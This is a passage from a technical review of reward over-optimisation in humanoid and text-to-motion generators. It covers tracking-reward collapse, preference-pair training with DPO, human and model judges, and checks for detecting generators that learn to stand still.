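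No version of Humanoid-LLA uses a binary reward, so the ablation does not test their criticism of binary rewards. Ling and colleagues compared binary and graded rewards in GenTrack with both anchors in place. The binary reward, which counted only success or failure, barely worsened the text scores: R@1 was 0.780 with the binary reward and 0.782 with the graded one, and FID was 0.021 and 0.020. Success was 93.12% and 93.55%, respectively.

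### Partial and near-total collapse

The ablation of *FlowHMR* makes the comparison harder to explain. Its generator uses the architecture of HY-Motion, the text-to-motion model that GenTrack also started from, but takes a video as input instead of text. It was trained with GRPO on a graded reward,

r = exp(−average position error / 0.15 m).

Trained on this reward alone, the generator reached 99.62% tracking success on internet videos, up from 78.79%. On a separate set of 185 sequences with known motions, its reconstruction error rose from 56 to 256 mm. Even after each pose was aligned with the true one, the error was 139 mm, compared with 31 mm before this training, so the model was getting the poses wrong as well as the path. The paper's example shows a figure that stays in place instead of reproducing the movement in the video. As with RLPF, the evidence for what motion remains is a picture,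 but the errors clearly show that the output no longer matches the input.

Adding the reward for agreement with the true motion brought the error back to 57 mm, with a success rate of 82.47%. In a sample of 300 videos, the difference between two outputs for the same video fell from 57 to 23 mm. The generator still followed each video, but its outputs for the same video had become much less varied.

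The table compares each generator before and after training on tracking feedback without a separate reward for matching the input.

| System | Model | Tracking feedback | Restraint on drift | Success | Match with the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPF (AMASS, MuJoCo) | Language model | Binary | KL penalty, weight 1.0 | 45% → 99% | R@3: 0.46 → 0.15 |
| FlowHMR | Flow matching | Graded | None described | 79% → 99.6% | Error: 56 → 256 mm |
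| GenTrack, no anchors | Flow matching | Graded | None | 92.6% → 94.6% | R@1: 0.774 → 0.749 |
| Humanoid-LLA, no distributional term | Language model | Graded | KL penalty | 69% → 85% | R@3: 0.331 → 0.342 |
| RobotMDM | Diffusion | Learned predictor | Supervised loss at every step | – | R@3: 0.680 → 0.684 |

No single column in the table separates the systems that collapsed from those that did not. One language model and one flow-matching model collapsed, while another of each type did not. FlowHMR collapsed despite its graded reward. The system with the largest stated KL penalty weight had one of the worst collapses, but its weight is not comparable with GenTrack's because one penalty applies to sequences of tokens and the other to denoising steps.

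The initial success rate could affect how much a tracking reward changes the generator. More than half of RLPF's original motions failed, which left the reward much to change. GenTrack's generator started at a 92.6% success rate. If failures were independent, all eight motions in a group of eight would succeed 54% of the time, and a binary reward would provide no training signal from those groups. This may be why the binary version of GenTrack changed so little. But FlowHMR started at 79%, higher than Humanoid-LLA's 69%, and still collapsed. FlowHMR also discarded every group in which all motions succeeded or all failed, which focused training on the cases where an easier motion gets a higher reward.

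The choice of training instructions doesn't explain the difference either. Liu and colleagues used only movements that their tracker could perform, about 70% of the dataset, so that success was possible on every instruction. FlowHMR filtered its training motions in much the same way.

Training length is perhaps the best remaining explanation. GenTrack's version without anchors moved toward collapse on every score, with higher success and FID and lower R@1 and diversity. Its training may have ended before it collapsed fully. Yue and colleagues do not report how long they trained, so the lengths of the two runs cannot be compared. *EasyTune* (2026), a method for fine-tuning motion generators, recommends stopping soon after the reward levels off, which would hide a later collapse.

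Ling and colleagues separately tested the effects of the anchors and of binary versus graded rewards, but only in a system that never came close to collapsing. In systems that did collapse, no experiment has shown that changing just one of these factors preserves the meaning of the motions, except by adding a reward for the text or the true motion. A useful next step would be to train GenTrack without anchors for much longer, once with each kind of reward, and measure R@1 at regular intervals. If R@1 levelled off near 0.75 with graded rewards but kept falling with binary ones, that would show that the form of the reward does matter.

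## Experiments with preference pairs and learned judges

Developers can also train a generator on preference pairs, each made up of two motions for the same instruction, with one marked better. The result depends heavily on who or what marks them. If a program marks the pairs by tracking error alone, a standing figure will usually beat a kick, though a person who has read the instruction "kick forward" would probably choose the kick.

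### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* rearranges the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, π_ref · exp(R/β) / Z, to find the reward that a given generator implies:

R(m, c) = β log[π(m | c) / π_ref(m | c)] + β log Z(c).

The method, DPO for short, assumes that the chance of one motion beating another is σ(R_w − R_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the subscripts stand for winner and loser. Z(c) is the same for both motions and cancels. The loss for one pair is then

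L = −log σ(β h), with
h = log[π(m_w | c) / π_ref(m_w | c)] − log[π(m_l | c) / π_ref(m_l | c)].

Here c is the instruction, m_w the winning motion, m_l the losing one, π the generator being trained, and π_ref a frozen earlier copy of it. The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the generator towards the winner relative to the loser, and β is the weight of the KL penalty in the original objective. At the start π equals π_ref, so h is zero and the loss is 0.69. Training needs only the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty now enters only through the reference model, π_ref.

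The loss depends on the winner's probability relative to the loser's, so it can fall while the winner becomes less likely. If the winner's probability drops from 10% to 5% and the loser's from 10% to 1%, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The 14 percentage points that the two motions lose go to motions outside the pair, which nobody has compared with anything.

DPO has a similar weakness when it is used to train diffusion generators. Calculating their exact probabilities takes a lot of compute, so the diffusion version of DPO replaces each log-ratio with the improvement in denoising error over the frozen copy. The generator can lower this loss by reconstructing preferred samples better or by reconstructing rejected samples worse, and making the rejected samples worse may just damage the model.

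Automatic comparisons also discard the size of a difference, much as GRPO's standardisation does. If standing wins every time, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β, so the KL limit does little to prevent this growth in long training. A variant called IPO replaces the loss with (h − 1/(2β))², which stops rewarding growth in h beyond 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 that limit is 5, where the winner's odds against the loser have grown about 148-fold.

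*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation appears when a model is trained on preference pairs. For motion generators, *SoPo* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies overfitting as a weakness when the pairs are fixed in advance, and biased sampling as a weakness when the generator keeps producing new ones.

### How PhysMoDPO forms its pairs

Zhang and colleagues built PhysMoDPO so that a frozen tracker takes part in every comparison. For the text-only version, they started from MotionStreamer, an existing generator, and sampled 12 motions per training instruction. A tracker of the *DeepMimic* type then tried to follow each one in simulation. Zhang and colleagues score the executed motion in up to four ways:

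- The tracking reward is the negative squared tracking error.
- The sliding reward is minus the share of frames in which a foot is less than 5 cm above the floor and moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
- The text reward is the cosine similarity between the instruction and the executed motion in the shared space of TMR, a text-motion encoder.
- The control reward applies when the user also specifies a path for some joints, such as a hand, and penalises squared distance from it.

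A motion wins a pair only if it beats the other on every reward that applies. The scores come from the executed motions, but the generator trains on the two motions it originally produced, since those are the outputs it can change.

The three motions below, with invented scores, are responses to "kick forward".

| Motion | Tracking | Sliding | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing figure | −0.01 | 0 | 0.35 |
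| Steady kick | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Overbalanced kick | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.65 |

When motions are compared on tracking alone, the standing figure beats both kicks. PhysMoDPO's rule prevents it from winning against either, because both kicks match the text better. The only valid pair has the steady kick as winner and the overbalanced kick as loser, which is the preference a developer would want the generator to learn.

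A weighted sum would again need a large enough weight on text, about 0.11 here if tracking and sliding each have a weight of 1. The rule is attractive mainly because it avoids such weights.

However, the rule does not actively discourage standing. A motion loses only if it is worse on every reward, and a standing figure with the best tracking score is never worse on tracking. It can even win if the other motion is a clumsy stumble that matches "kick forward" less well than standing does. So the protection depends on the text encoder ranking standing below most real attempts.

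The rule also discards many comparisons. Twelve samples make 66 possible pairs. If the three text-only rewards were independent, one motion would beat the other on all three in about a quarter of the pairs (16 or 17). Adding the control reward would lower that to an eighth. For a difficult instruction, where the motions that match the text best are also the hardest to track, there may be almost no valid pairs, so the generator would learn little about the instructions that need the most work.

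The full loss adds a supervised term, which trains the generator to reproduce the winning motions:

L = L_DPO(winner, loser) + λ · L_supervised(winner).

Zhang and colleagues include it because training on preferences alone may drift and make the samples worse. They repeat the whole procedure for several rounds, drawing new samples from the improved generator each time.

The text-only generator improved modestly. R@3 on executed motions rose from 0.831 to 0.852, and FID fell from 49.1 to 48.3. Human recordings run through the same simulation had an FID of 34.1. When Zhang and colleagues retargeted the motions to a simulated Unitree G1, R@3 rose from 0.756 to 0.764, whereas supervised training on the preferred motions alone lowered it to 0.743.

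### Why tracking alone improved the scores

The reward ablation used a different generator, OmniControl, which takes an instruction and target paths for chosen joints. The table combines the ablation results with related tests from the paper. Lower values are better in every column except jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes and has no fixed ideal.

| Version | Control error | Text-motion distance | FID | Jerk |
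|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.200 | 4.24 | 5.82 | 115.1 |
| Tracking reward | 0.147 | 3.43 | 1.61 | 74.8 |
| + control reward | 0.145 | 3.41 | 1.45 | 74.5 |
| + sliding reward | 0.142 | 3.40 | 1.21 | 68.4 |
| + text reward (all four) | 0.142 | 3.36 | 1.17 | 72.1 |
| All four, as a weighted sum | 0.148 | 3.45 | 1.61 | 79.0 |
| All four, no supervised term | 0.235 | 4.21 | 5.28 | 116.8 |
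| Supervised term only | 0.154 | 3.58 | 2.63 | 92.6 |
| Human recordings, simulated | 0.054 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 63.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the tracking reward alone made motions more conservative and training diverge sooner. It still improved on the starting model in every column of their results table and achieved most of the full method's gain. The text reward reduced the text-motion distance only from 3.40 to 3.36, although Yue and colleagues' ablation would suggest that this reward is essential. The text reward also raised jerk, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more dynamic movement.

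The supervised term explains much of this. Training on all four rewards without it gave an FID of 5.28 and a larger control error than the starting model's, while training with the term but no DPO gave an FID of 2.63. Combining DPO with the supervised term works much better than using either alone, but the supervised term seems to keep the generator usable. Each winner is one of the generator's own attempts at the instruction, so copying it resembles the filtered training that Ling and colleagues tried, which lost little meaning.

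The starting model was also unusually easy to improve, because its developers had trained it with one controlled joint at a time, while the test specified a random number of joints. When Zhang and colleagues retrained OmniControl to match the test, without any physics reward, it reached an FID of 0.75. PhysMoDPO then lowered FID to 0.66, while R@3 fell from 0.758 to 0.755. Much of the improvement in the ablation may therefore come from training with several controlled joints, which the generator would get under almost any reward. The target paths probably help too, since a sample that follows a moving target for the hand or pelvis cannot stand still.

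Then there is the length of training. The reward ablation covers a single round. Imagine a generator that stands still in response to 1% of kick instructions, and suppose each round trains it to copy the best-tracked of 12 samples. The chance that at least one sample is a standing figure is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

If the generator learned to copy the winning motions perfectly, it would stand still 11% of the time after one round, 76% after two and almost always after three. A generator that started out standing still 10% of the time would reach 72% after one round. Real training copies less closely, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they chose among several valid pairs, but a one-round test could easily miss a collapse that three rounds would produce. With all four rewards, three rounds improved FID from 1.17 to 0.93 and jerk from 72.1 to 62.3. The paper does not report the same test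 with the tracking reward alone.

The ablation also doesn't test tracking alone on the text-only generator, or tracking alone without the supervised term, which would be the closest match to the version of RLPF that collapsed. It is good evidence that a tracking reward can be harmless for a short time when the generator also learns to copy its own winning motions, but weak evidence about what the tracking reward does by itself.

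The weighted sum did no better than tracking alone on any score. Zhang and colleagues argue that such sums are sensitive to their weights and are prone to reward hacking. But they compared only one weighted version, and better weights might have closed the gap.

The value of β mattered more. FID was 2.42 at β = 1, 1.17 at β = 20 and 4.41 at β = 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result at β = 50 to overly aggressive preference updates. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to β, so a larger β gives the preferences more weight against the supervised term, even though in theory it keeps the final generator closer to the frozen copy.

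In PhysMoDPO's user study, 20 participants watched videos of a real G1 robot. Each of 80 questions paired a PhysMoDPO video with one from either OmniControl or MaskedMimic, a controller that turns text directly into simulated movement. Participants compared the videos on text match, smoothness and stability, and could answer that the two were similar. They favoured PhysMoDPO on all three. The study did not include the supervised-only version or any of the reward ablations, so it supports the system as a whole but does not show which part participants were responding to.

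### People as judges

No person chose any of PhysMoDPO's training pairs, so the word "preference" is slightly misleading. The 20 participants only evaluated the finished system. Human comparisons are slower to collect, and *MotionFlux* (2025) describes creating preference pairs as a central challenge for text-to-motion models.

*Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference* (2024), an early attempt, collected 3,528 labelled pairs of motions from MotionGPT, a language-model generator. The labellers needed no expertise or motion-capture equipment, since judging which of two backflips is better is much easier than performing one.

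Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level Causal LLM-based Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Alignment*, released 101,490 human preference pairs along with a generator called MoTiGA. For each description, an annotator saw two motions from the generator side by side, in random order, and either chose the one that matched the text or marked both as matching or both as wrong. Two inspectors checked the work, and a batch went forward only if at least 98% of it passed.

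These labels directly measure how well a motion follows the instruction, so a standing figure should lose to any recognisable kick. If both motions are standing figures, the comparison cannot help, but marking both as wrong at least records the failure.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked 15 people with animation experience to compare MoTiGA with other generators on 400 descriptions each, with three people judging every comparison. They preferred MoTiGA to the version before human alignment 57.8% of the time. With 400 descriptions, the standard error is at most about 2.5 points, so the improvement is probably real, though modest for so many labels. They preferred MoTiGA to the older MotionGPT 69.5% of the time, but that result also reflects a difference in architecture.

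In *MotionRFT*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a network as a judge, using human comparisons from an existing collection, MotionPercept. The network correctly predicted which of two motions people had preferred about 86% of the time, roughly one percentage point better than the earlier predictor MotionCritic.

This predictor does not take the instruction as input, so a human preference score can have the same flaw as a tracking reward. If people find a quiet standing figure more natural than an awkward kick, the score favours standing even when the instruction was to kick. The score can reflect whether a motion matches the instruction only if people were asked to judge that and the network receives the text.

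MotionRFT's reward gives a weight of 1 each to text match and similarity to the recorded motion, and 0.002 each to human preference and a score for how real the motion looks. The raw scores may have different ranges, so the weights do not directly measure each term's influence, but Tan and colleagues describe preference as secondary.

They do not use DPO either. Their judge is a differentiable network, so they pass its gradient straight into the generator at each denoising step, using their earlier method EasyTune. For MLD, a diffusion generator, R@1 rose from 0.504 to 0.593 and FID fell from 0.450 to 0.101. EasyTune with a single text-motion reward had already reached an R@1 of 0.581 and an FID of 0.132. Human preference, the realism score and a new training schedule were added together to get the remaining gain, so the contribution of the human data is unclear.

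The variation among motions for the same text fell from 2.27 to 1.64, as expected when a generator concentrates on high-scoring motions. Tan and colleagues also ran a user study on 100 instructions, with five people judging each motion. People rated the fine-tuned model above MLD for text match, fidelity and coherence over time. That study tested the EasyTune version, so it does not show whether the human preference score helped.

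### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so it can in principle check whether a figure performs the requested movement. *AToM* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, to label preference pairs for a motion generator based on MotionGPT. GPT-4 composed 5,276 instructions from short descriptions in HumanML3D, and the generator produced six to ten motions for each, about 47,000 in all.

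Han and colleagues rendered every motion as video and gave GPT-4V every eighth frame, the instruction and a scoring rule. The errors they tested were missing actions, actions in the wrong order and the wrong number of repetitions. For the order task, a motion scored 5 if all three requested actions appeared in the right order, 4 if the order was wrong, and 1 if all three were missing, as they normally would be for a standing figure. They paired motions whose scores differed by more than a set threshold, which gave about 80,000 pairs.

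Training used IPO and LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table compares the resulting model with MotionGPT, using automatic scores and the judgements of 50 participants.

| Task | R@3 | FID | AToM preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | 0.403 → 0.412 | 0.655 → 0.613 | 74.4% |
| Number of repetitions | 0.406 → 0.407 | 1.409 → 1.165 | 70.0% |
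| No missing actions | 0.350 → 0.360 | 0.340 → 0.400 | 84.4% |

Participants saw a clear improvement where R@3 barely changed, and their preference was strongest on the task where FID got worse. Retrieval scores are based on a single point representing the whole movement, so a missing jump between two walks may change them very little, although a viewer would notice it at once. Each participant judged only five pairs per task, but the preferences are too large to dismiss.

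Han and colleagues also compared GPT-4V's labels with the early human labels, using about 3,500 pairs for each. FID was 0.177 with GPT-4V's labels and 0.260 with human labels, while R@1 was nearly the same at 0.410 and 0.402. The generator trained on human labels also produced less varied motions for the same text, scoring 2.53 compared with 3.03. These results do not establish that GPT-4V is the better judge, because the instructions and training methods also differed.

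When Han and colleagues trained all the generator's weights instead of using LoRA, R@3 on the order task fell to 0.296 and FID rose to 2.131, both much worse than before any preference training. This resembles the result for PhysMoDPO without its supervised term. The preference pairs were the same as in the LoRA run and reflected the instructions, so labels that take the text into account are evidently not enough if training can move the generator too far from its starting point.

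AToM has no physics simulation, so GPT-4V could give full marks to a kick that would topple a robot. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GROVE*, put a learned judge inside the simulator. They train a controller directly for each instruction, with no reference motion and no preference pairs, using the reward

R = w_V · R_V + w_L · R_L.

R_V measures how well the body's current pose matches the instruction in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Rendering each pose would be slow, so Cui and colleagues trained a small network on 1.7 million frames to predict CLIP's features directly from the joint angles. R_L is reward code that a language model writes for the task, for example to check joint positions or speeds. If R_V falls for eight steps in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes new code.

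Thirty people rated the resulting movements from 0 to 10 for five unusual instructions, such as conducting an orchestra. Task completion averaged 7.92 with both rewards, 6.65 with only the language model's code and 6.79 with only the pose score. An earlier system that applied CLIP to rendered simulator images scored 6.11.

When trained on the instruction "running while jumping hurdles" with only the language model's reward code or only a CLIP reward based on simulator images, the humanoid ran but barely left the ground. It skipped the riskiest part of the instruction, much as a policy trained with a tracking reward can skip a difficult kick. With both rewards, it jumped. Cui and colleagues do not compare the returns of jumping and running under each reward, so the omission could be specification gaming or failed exploration.

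Scoring one pose at a time can also reward a figure frozen in mid-kick, since it could match "kick" in every frame without ever kicking. Gravity makes that pose hard to hold, and the code in R_L can require movement, but neither safeguard is certain to work for a gesture such as a wave.

The judges in these systems receive different information, and only two of the systems run a physics simulation during training.

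| System | Source of the judgement | Instruction available to the judge | Physics in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMoDPO | Tracker, sliding rule, text encoder | Text encoder only | Yes |
| MoTiGA | Human annotators | Yes | No |
| MotionRFT | Text encoder, learned human preference, realism score | Text encoder only | No |
| AToM | GPT-4V | Yes | No |
| GROVE | CLIP features, code from a language model | Yes | Yes |

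Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MotionRFT cannot fully ensure that its motions are physically plausible for real humanoids. The same must hold for MoTiGA and AToM, because their judges also compare animations, in which an impossible kick may look better than a possible one. PhysMoDPO does test execution, but it relies on a single text encoder to recognise the kick. A natural next experiment would show annotators, or a vision-language model, videos of the executed motions together with the instruction. A fall and a missing kick would then both count against a motion in the same comparison.

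## How semantic rewards and test scores can be misled

A text-alignment reward favors kicking when the instruction is "kick forward". But the reward comes from a learned model, and training may produce motions that raise the score without being better kicks. Researchers often test generators with similar models, which can miss the same faults.

### Too much of the right movement

*EasyTune* fine-tunes generators on a text-motion reward without any physics, and its appendix shows what can happen when training runs too long. When told to stand up, lift the right foot and put it back down, the over-trained figure keeps lifting its foot. When told to squat, then stand up and move forward, it moves forward while squatting.

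Unlike a standing figure, these motions contain the movement that the text mentions. The reward is

R(m, c) = τ · E_m(m) · E_t(c),

where E_m(m) is a single vector for the whole motion, E_t(c) is a vector for the text and τ is a learned scale. Nothing in the formula requires the foot to come down, and a longer lift may well bring the two vectors closer together. The reward model's training probably doesn't help. *EasyTune* builds preference pairs from a dataset of recordings: the recording that belongs to a text wins, and the wrong recording that the model ranks highest loses. Both are real human movements, so the model never trains on a foot that stays in the air.

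The reward seems to measure some realism. Given an empty text, the model scored a recorded motion above a generated one in 48 of 50 cases. But the generated motions came from a generator that had not yet trained on the reward. Training can remove the features that distinguished them from recorded motions, so the result is little evidence of how the reward would score motions from an over-trained generator.

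*EasyTune* recommends early stopping based on a validation set, and also a KL penalty, which its main results did not use. Adding the penalty lowered R@1 from 0.581 to 0.575 and worsened FID from 0.132 to 0.172, while diversity rose from 9.465 to 9.482, slightly closer to the 9.503 of real motions. These results are weak evidence that the penalty fixes the problem, and the paper does not count how often a foot stays up with and without it. In its user study, the fine-tuned models did better on average, but they could still have failed badly on a few instructions.

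### A judge that favours jerky movement

Some misleading scores favour excessive movement rather than stillness. *PhySA* had four vision-language models rate the aesthetic quality of about 100 clips of a simulated humanoid on a scale from 0 to 10. Clips with higher joint acceleration, which measures jerkiness, tended to receive higher ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the four models, with a mean of 0.66. *PhySA* suggests that the models associate large, energetic movements with confidence and small, smooth ones with stiffness. A controller trained to maximise these ratings could therefore learn to move jerkily.

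The correlation of 0.66 is less general than it looks, because the clips came from two controllers, one much jerkier than the other. Part of the correlation reflects the difference between those two, which may also have differed in posture or gait. In a further test, *PhySA* trained controllers to keep the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, without limiting jerkiness. At the strongest setting, joint acceleration was almost five times that of the smooth controller (1,038 compared with 213), but the average rating was nearly the same (5.01 compared with 4.92).

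We can learn even less about the bias from the training experiments, because the reward did not depend on what the robot was doing at the time. *PhySA* requested a new rating every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to every step until the next one. A rating of 6 added 0.05 per step whether the robot walked, kicked or stood. As *PhySA* notes, a constant like this only changes the reward for staying upright, much like a survival bonus. Training with the rating but without the smoothness module raised joint acceleration by 136%, but the rating could not have rewarded individual jerky movements. In the full system, quadrupling the rating's weight made no measurable difference across 30 pairs of runs.

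In an early pilot, the humanoid ended up sitting down. The vision-language model had rated it near zero while it was still learning to stay upright, and a rating of zero subtracts from the reward at every step.

As a remedy, *PhySA* uses a separate module to adjust the physical penalties during training. In one long run, the full system reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method, but three new runs gave a reduction of only 7.2%, which was not statistically significant. The gain also did not carry over to another simulator, IsaacLab, or to the Unitree G1.

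### Better text scores with less motion

A reward for video editing can also favor stillness. If an editing model gives a walking person a red coat, the person should keep walking. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines a composite reward that measures how well the edit follows the instruction, how well it preserves the source video, and how consistent it is from frame to frame. The consistency component has the same weakness as a tracking reward, since a frozen video is perfectly consistent whatever the instruction was.

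Li and colleagues made three variants of each of 120 edited videos. The first showed every second frame twice, the second showed every fourth frame four times, and the third froze the first frame. The composite scored at least one variant above the original in 97% of cases. Without the consistency part, it still did so in 62%, so the other two parts offered little protection.

They then optimised against the composite in two ways. Adjusting the random noise behind a single generated video reduced motion by 55% and raised CLIP-T, a text-match score, from 0.61 to 0.72. Fine-tuning the editing model reduced motion by 61% and raised CLIP-T by 0.05.

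The 61% loss applies only to videos whose original edits contained genuine motion; over all videos the loss was 28%. The subset also appears to be tiny, because Li and colleagues report that their own reward beat the composite on every video in it with a p-value of 0.016, the value that six wins out of six would give. On a second editing model, the composite increased motion by 19%, so the collapse depends on the model as well as the reward.

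CLIP-T could rise because a still picture of a red coat matches "red coat" as well as a moving one does. An instruction that describes movement, such as "kick forward", should protect better against this, and R@3 did fall sharply when RLPF's generator collapsed. Partial losses of motion are harder to detect. Claude Opus 4.8, as a judge, scored frozen videos 3.71 out of 7, but scored videos with the mildest loss of motion 5.38 and the originals 5.29. In a separate study with 25 people, 96% of votes favoured the original over the mildest variant.

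Rewarding motion alone would not have solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained a new reward model that also takes the differences between successive frames as input. Its training examples included videos with too little motion and videos with fake motion, made by shifting and rotating each frame at random. Fine-tuning on this reward changed motion by only 1% on the first editing model and 9% on the second. Without the fake-motion examples in training, the reward model preferred the real video to the shaking one only 53% of the time, close to chance. A humanoid reward for joint movement would probably need similar examples.

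### Tracking success above that of real motion

Ling and colleagues compared sources of robot motion on the same 1,024 instructions, using the SONIC tracker to execute every motion. Kimodo is a text-to-motion generator with a version for the G1. Path error is how far the robot's path was from the reference.

| Source | Tracking success | Path error | R@1 | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
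| Retargeted human recordings | 91.41% | 0.402 m | 0.849 | 0 | 36.71 |
| GenTrack's initial generator | 91.89% | 0.381 m | 0.774 | 0.023 | 36.38 |
| Kimodo | 98.63% | 0.101 m | 0.500 | 0.122 | 35.69 |

Kimodo's motions are much easier to track than the recordings, but much less likely to match their own text better than any other text. This combination is a warning sign. The recordings show what people did when given the same kinds of instructions, including difficult ones, so a generator that beats them by seven points on tracking may be avoiding difficult movements.

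The generator may also be producing cleaner motion. Recordings can fail because retargeting added faults, and if a generator produces the same action without those faults, its higher success rate reflects a real improvement. Kimodo's references had less foot sliding, at 0.087 m/s compared with 0.126 m/s. The low path error is consistent with either explanation, because the robot will stay close to its path if the reference is well made or if the reference covers little distance.

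Kimodo has not collapsed into a standing figure. Half of its motions were closest to their own text, and its diversity was only 3% below that of the recordings and higher than that of GenTrack's version without anchors. Its low R@1 may also partly reflect a difference in style, if the encoders used to compute the score learned from data like GenTrack's. Beating the recordings by a small margin is even less informative, because GenTrack's initial generator did so before any reward training, as did the generator that Memmesheimer and Behnke tested.

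The percentages correspond to 88 failures for the recordings and 14 for Kimodo, so the recording failed and Kimodo succeeded on between 74 and 88 instructions. Someone could check these cases directly in an afternoon by watching both motions for each instruction and noting whether Kimodo performed the same action, an easier version of it or something else.

### When similar encoders train and test a generator

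Generated motions can also score better than real ones on text matching. In *EasyTune*'s tests, recordings had an R@1 of 0.511 and a text-motion distance of 2.974, while the fine-tuned generator reached 0.581 and 2.637. *No MoCap Needed* (Macaluso, Mandelli and colleagues, 2025) used the retrieval network TMR as the only reward and trained on instructions without matching recordings. It tested two generators on two datasets. One of the four combinations reached an R@1 of 0.413, slightly above the 0.401 of the dataset's recordings, and the other three stayed well below.

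A generated kick may score higher than a recorded one because a textbook kick fits the word "kick" better than one particular person's kick does. But the generator may also have learned to produce features that the encoders wrongly score as a good match. If the test uses the same encoders as the reward, or similar ones trained on the same data, those features will raise the test score too.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let Q be how well a motion really matches its text, and let the reward score be S = Q + e and the test score T = Q + e′, where e and e′ are errors with the same variance σₑ² and a correlation of ρ. Assume that everything is normally distributed and that the errors are independent of Q, which has a variance of σ_Q². If one selects motions whose reward score is higher by one point, the expected gains are

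real match: σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σₑ²)
test score: (σ_Q² + ρσₑ²) / (σ_Q² + σₑ²).

With equal variances and an error correlation of ρ = 0.6, a one-point gain in the reward corresponds to a gain of 0.5 in the real match and 0.8 in the test score. If the reward and the test use identical encoders, ρ is 1 and the test score rises by the full point. The test score matches the true gain only when the errors are uncorrelated. Strong optimisation can even make the real match worse.

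RLPF's collapse result is largely safe from this problem. Neither the base model nor the version trained on tracking alone was optimised against the encoders, so errors shared by the reward and the test cannot explain the collapsed model's fall in R@3. The versions with an alignment term are more exposed, because Yue and colleagues rewarded them for a small distance between learned vectors, and the text-motion distance in the tests is the same kind of quantity. With text alignment on CMU, that distance improved while R@1 and FID got worse, which would be expected if part of the gain were specific to the distance. However, R@3 also improved.

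PhysMoDPO takes its text reward from TMR, so testing it with TMR or a similar model would be partly circular. In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all of the improvement in text-motion distance came before they added the text reward, which limits how much this circularity could explain. The text-only generator is harder to judge because its modest gain in R@3 came from training with the text reward. People in the user study also preferred PhysMoDPO's match with the text, and their judgments do not depend on TMR.

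Ling and colleagues used different text encoders for training and testing, but they trained and tested one version of GenTrack with the same tracker, SONIC.

### Checks that would catch a standing figure

Five fairly simple checks would make a collapse like RLPF's hard to miss. Developers should apply them to the executed motion as well as the reference, since the tracker can also leave out a movement.

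| Check | How to do it | Result for a generator that always stands |
|---|---|---|
| Motion amplitude | Divide each joint's range of movement by its range in a recording for the same instruction | Close to 0 |
| Root displacement | Measure how far the pelvis travels and compare it with the recording | Close to 0, even for "walk forward" |
| Action variety | Label each motion with an action and compute the entropy of the labels | 0 |
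| Constant-standing baseline | Use one standing clip as the answer to every instruction and compute all the usual scores | About the same scores as the baseline |
| Blind human matching | Show people the motion and ask which of several instructions it follows | Chance level |

Averages can hide a partial collapse. If a fifth of the motions are standing figures and the rest are normal, the average amplitude falls by only a fifth. A better measure is the share of motions with, say, less than 10% of the recorded amplitude, reported with a list of the instructions that produced them. Amplitude is also a safer measure than joint acceleration, which rose almost fivefold when *PhySA* used a coarser time step in the same simulator.

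Root displacement detects a failure that amplitude would miss. *PhySA* examined controllers trained with Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward code. The robot's legs moved constantly, but it ended each episode less than 3 mm from where it had started and still earned nearly the full survival bonus. Displacement cannot detect a missing kick or wave, since those motions may not move the pelvis much, so developers need both measures.

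For action variety, Ling and colleagues define an entropy over action categories as a guard against degenerate output, but they give no values. If pₖ is the share of motions with label k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

A generator that performs eight actions equally often has an action entropy of 3 bits, even if it picks them at random and ignores the instructions. A table of requested actions against performed ones would reveal the mismatch, and would also show which actions a generator had replaced with standing.

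The constant-standing baseline takes almost no compute and helps to interpret the other scores. Its R@k is known in advance. A single fixed motion always ranks the texts in the same order, so in a batch of N texts exactly k of them are among its k closest, and R@k is k/N for any constant motion and any encoder. Text-motion distance is not fixed in this way, and it could make a bland motion look better than a wrong one. If motion vectors are spread out in the same way as text vectors, a motion at the centre of them all has half the average squared distance of a motion made for the wrong instruction. RLPF's collapsed model had a large distance, so it did not score well this way, but another encoder might place a standing figure closer to the centre.

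Developers could extend the baseline into a series like the one Li and colleagues built for video. They could shrink every joint's movement in recorded motions towards a standing pose, to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its original size. A score that does not worsen as a kick shrinks to half its height cannot show that a generator has kept its kicks intact.

Human raters can test whether a motion matches its instruction without relying on an encoder, by watching the motion and choosing the instruction from several options. The raters should not know which system produced the motion, and the wrong options should include similar actions, such as a kick with the other leg or a step forward. With four options, random guessing would be correct 25% of the time, and 200 motions judged once each give a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Raters should also judge retargeted recordings, because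 some descriptions are too vague to match reliably. A "no clear action" option would let raters report a standing figure instead of guessing.
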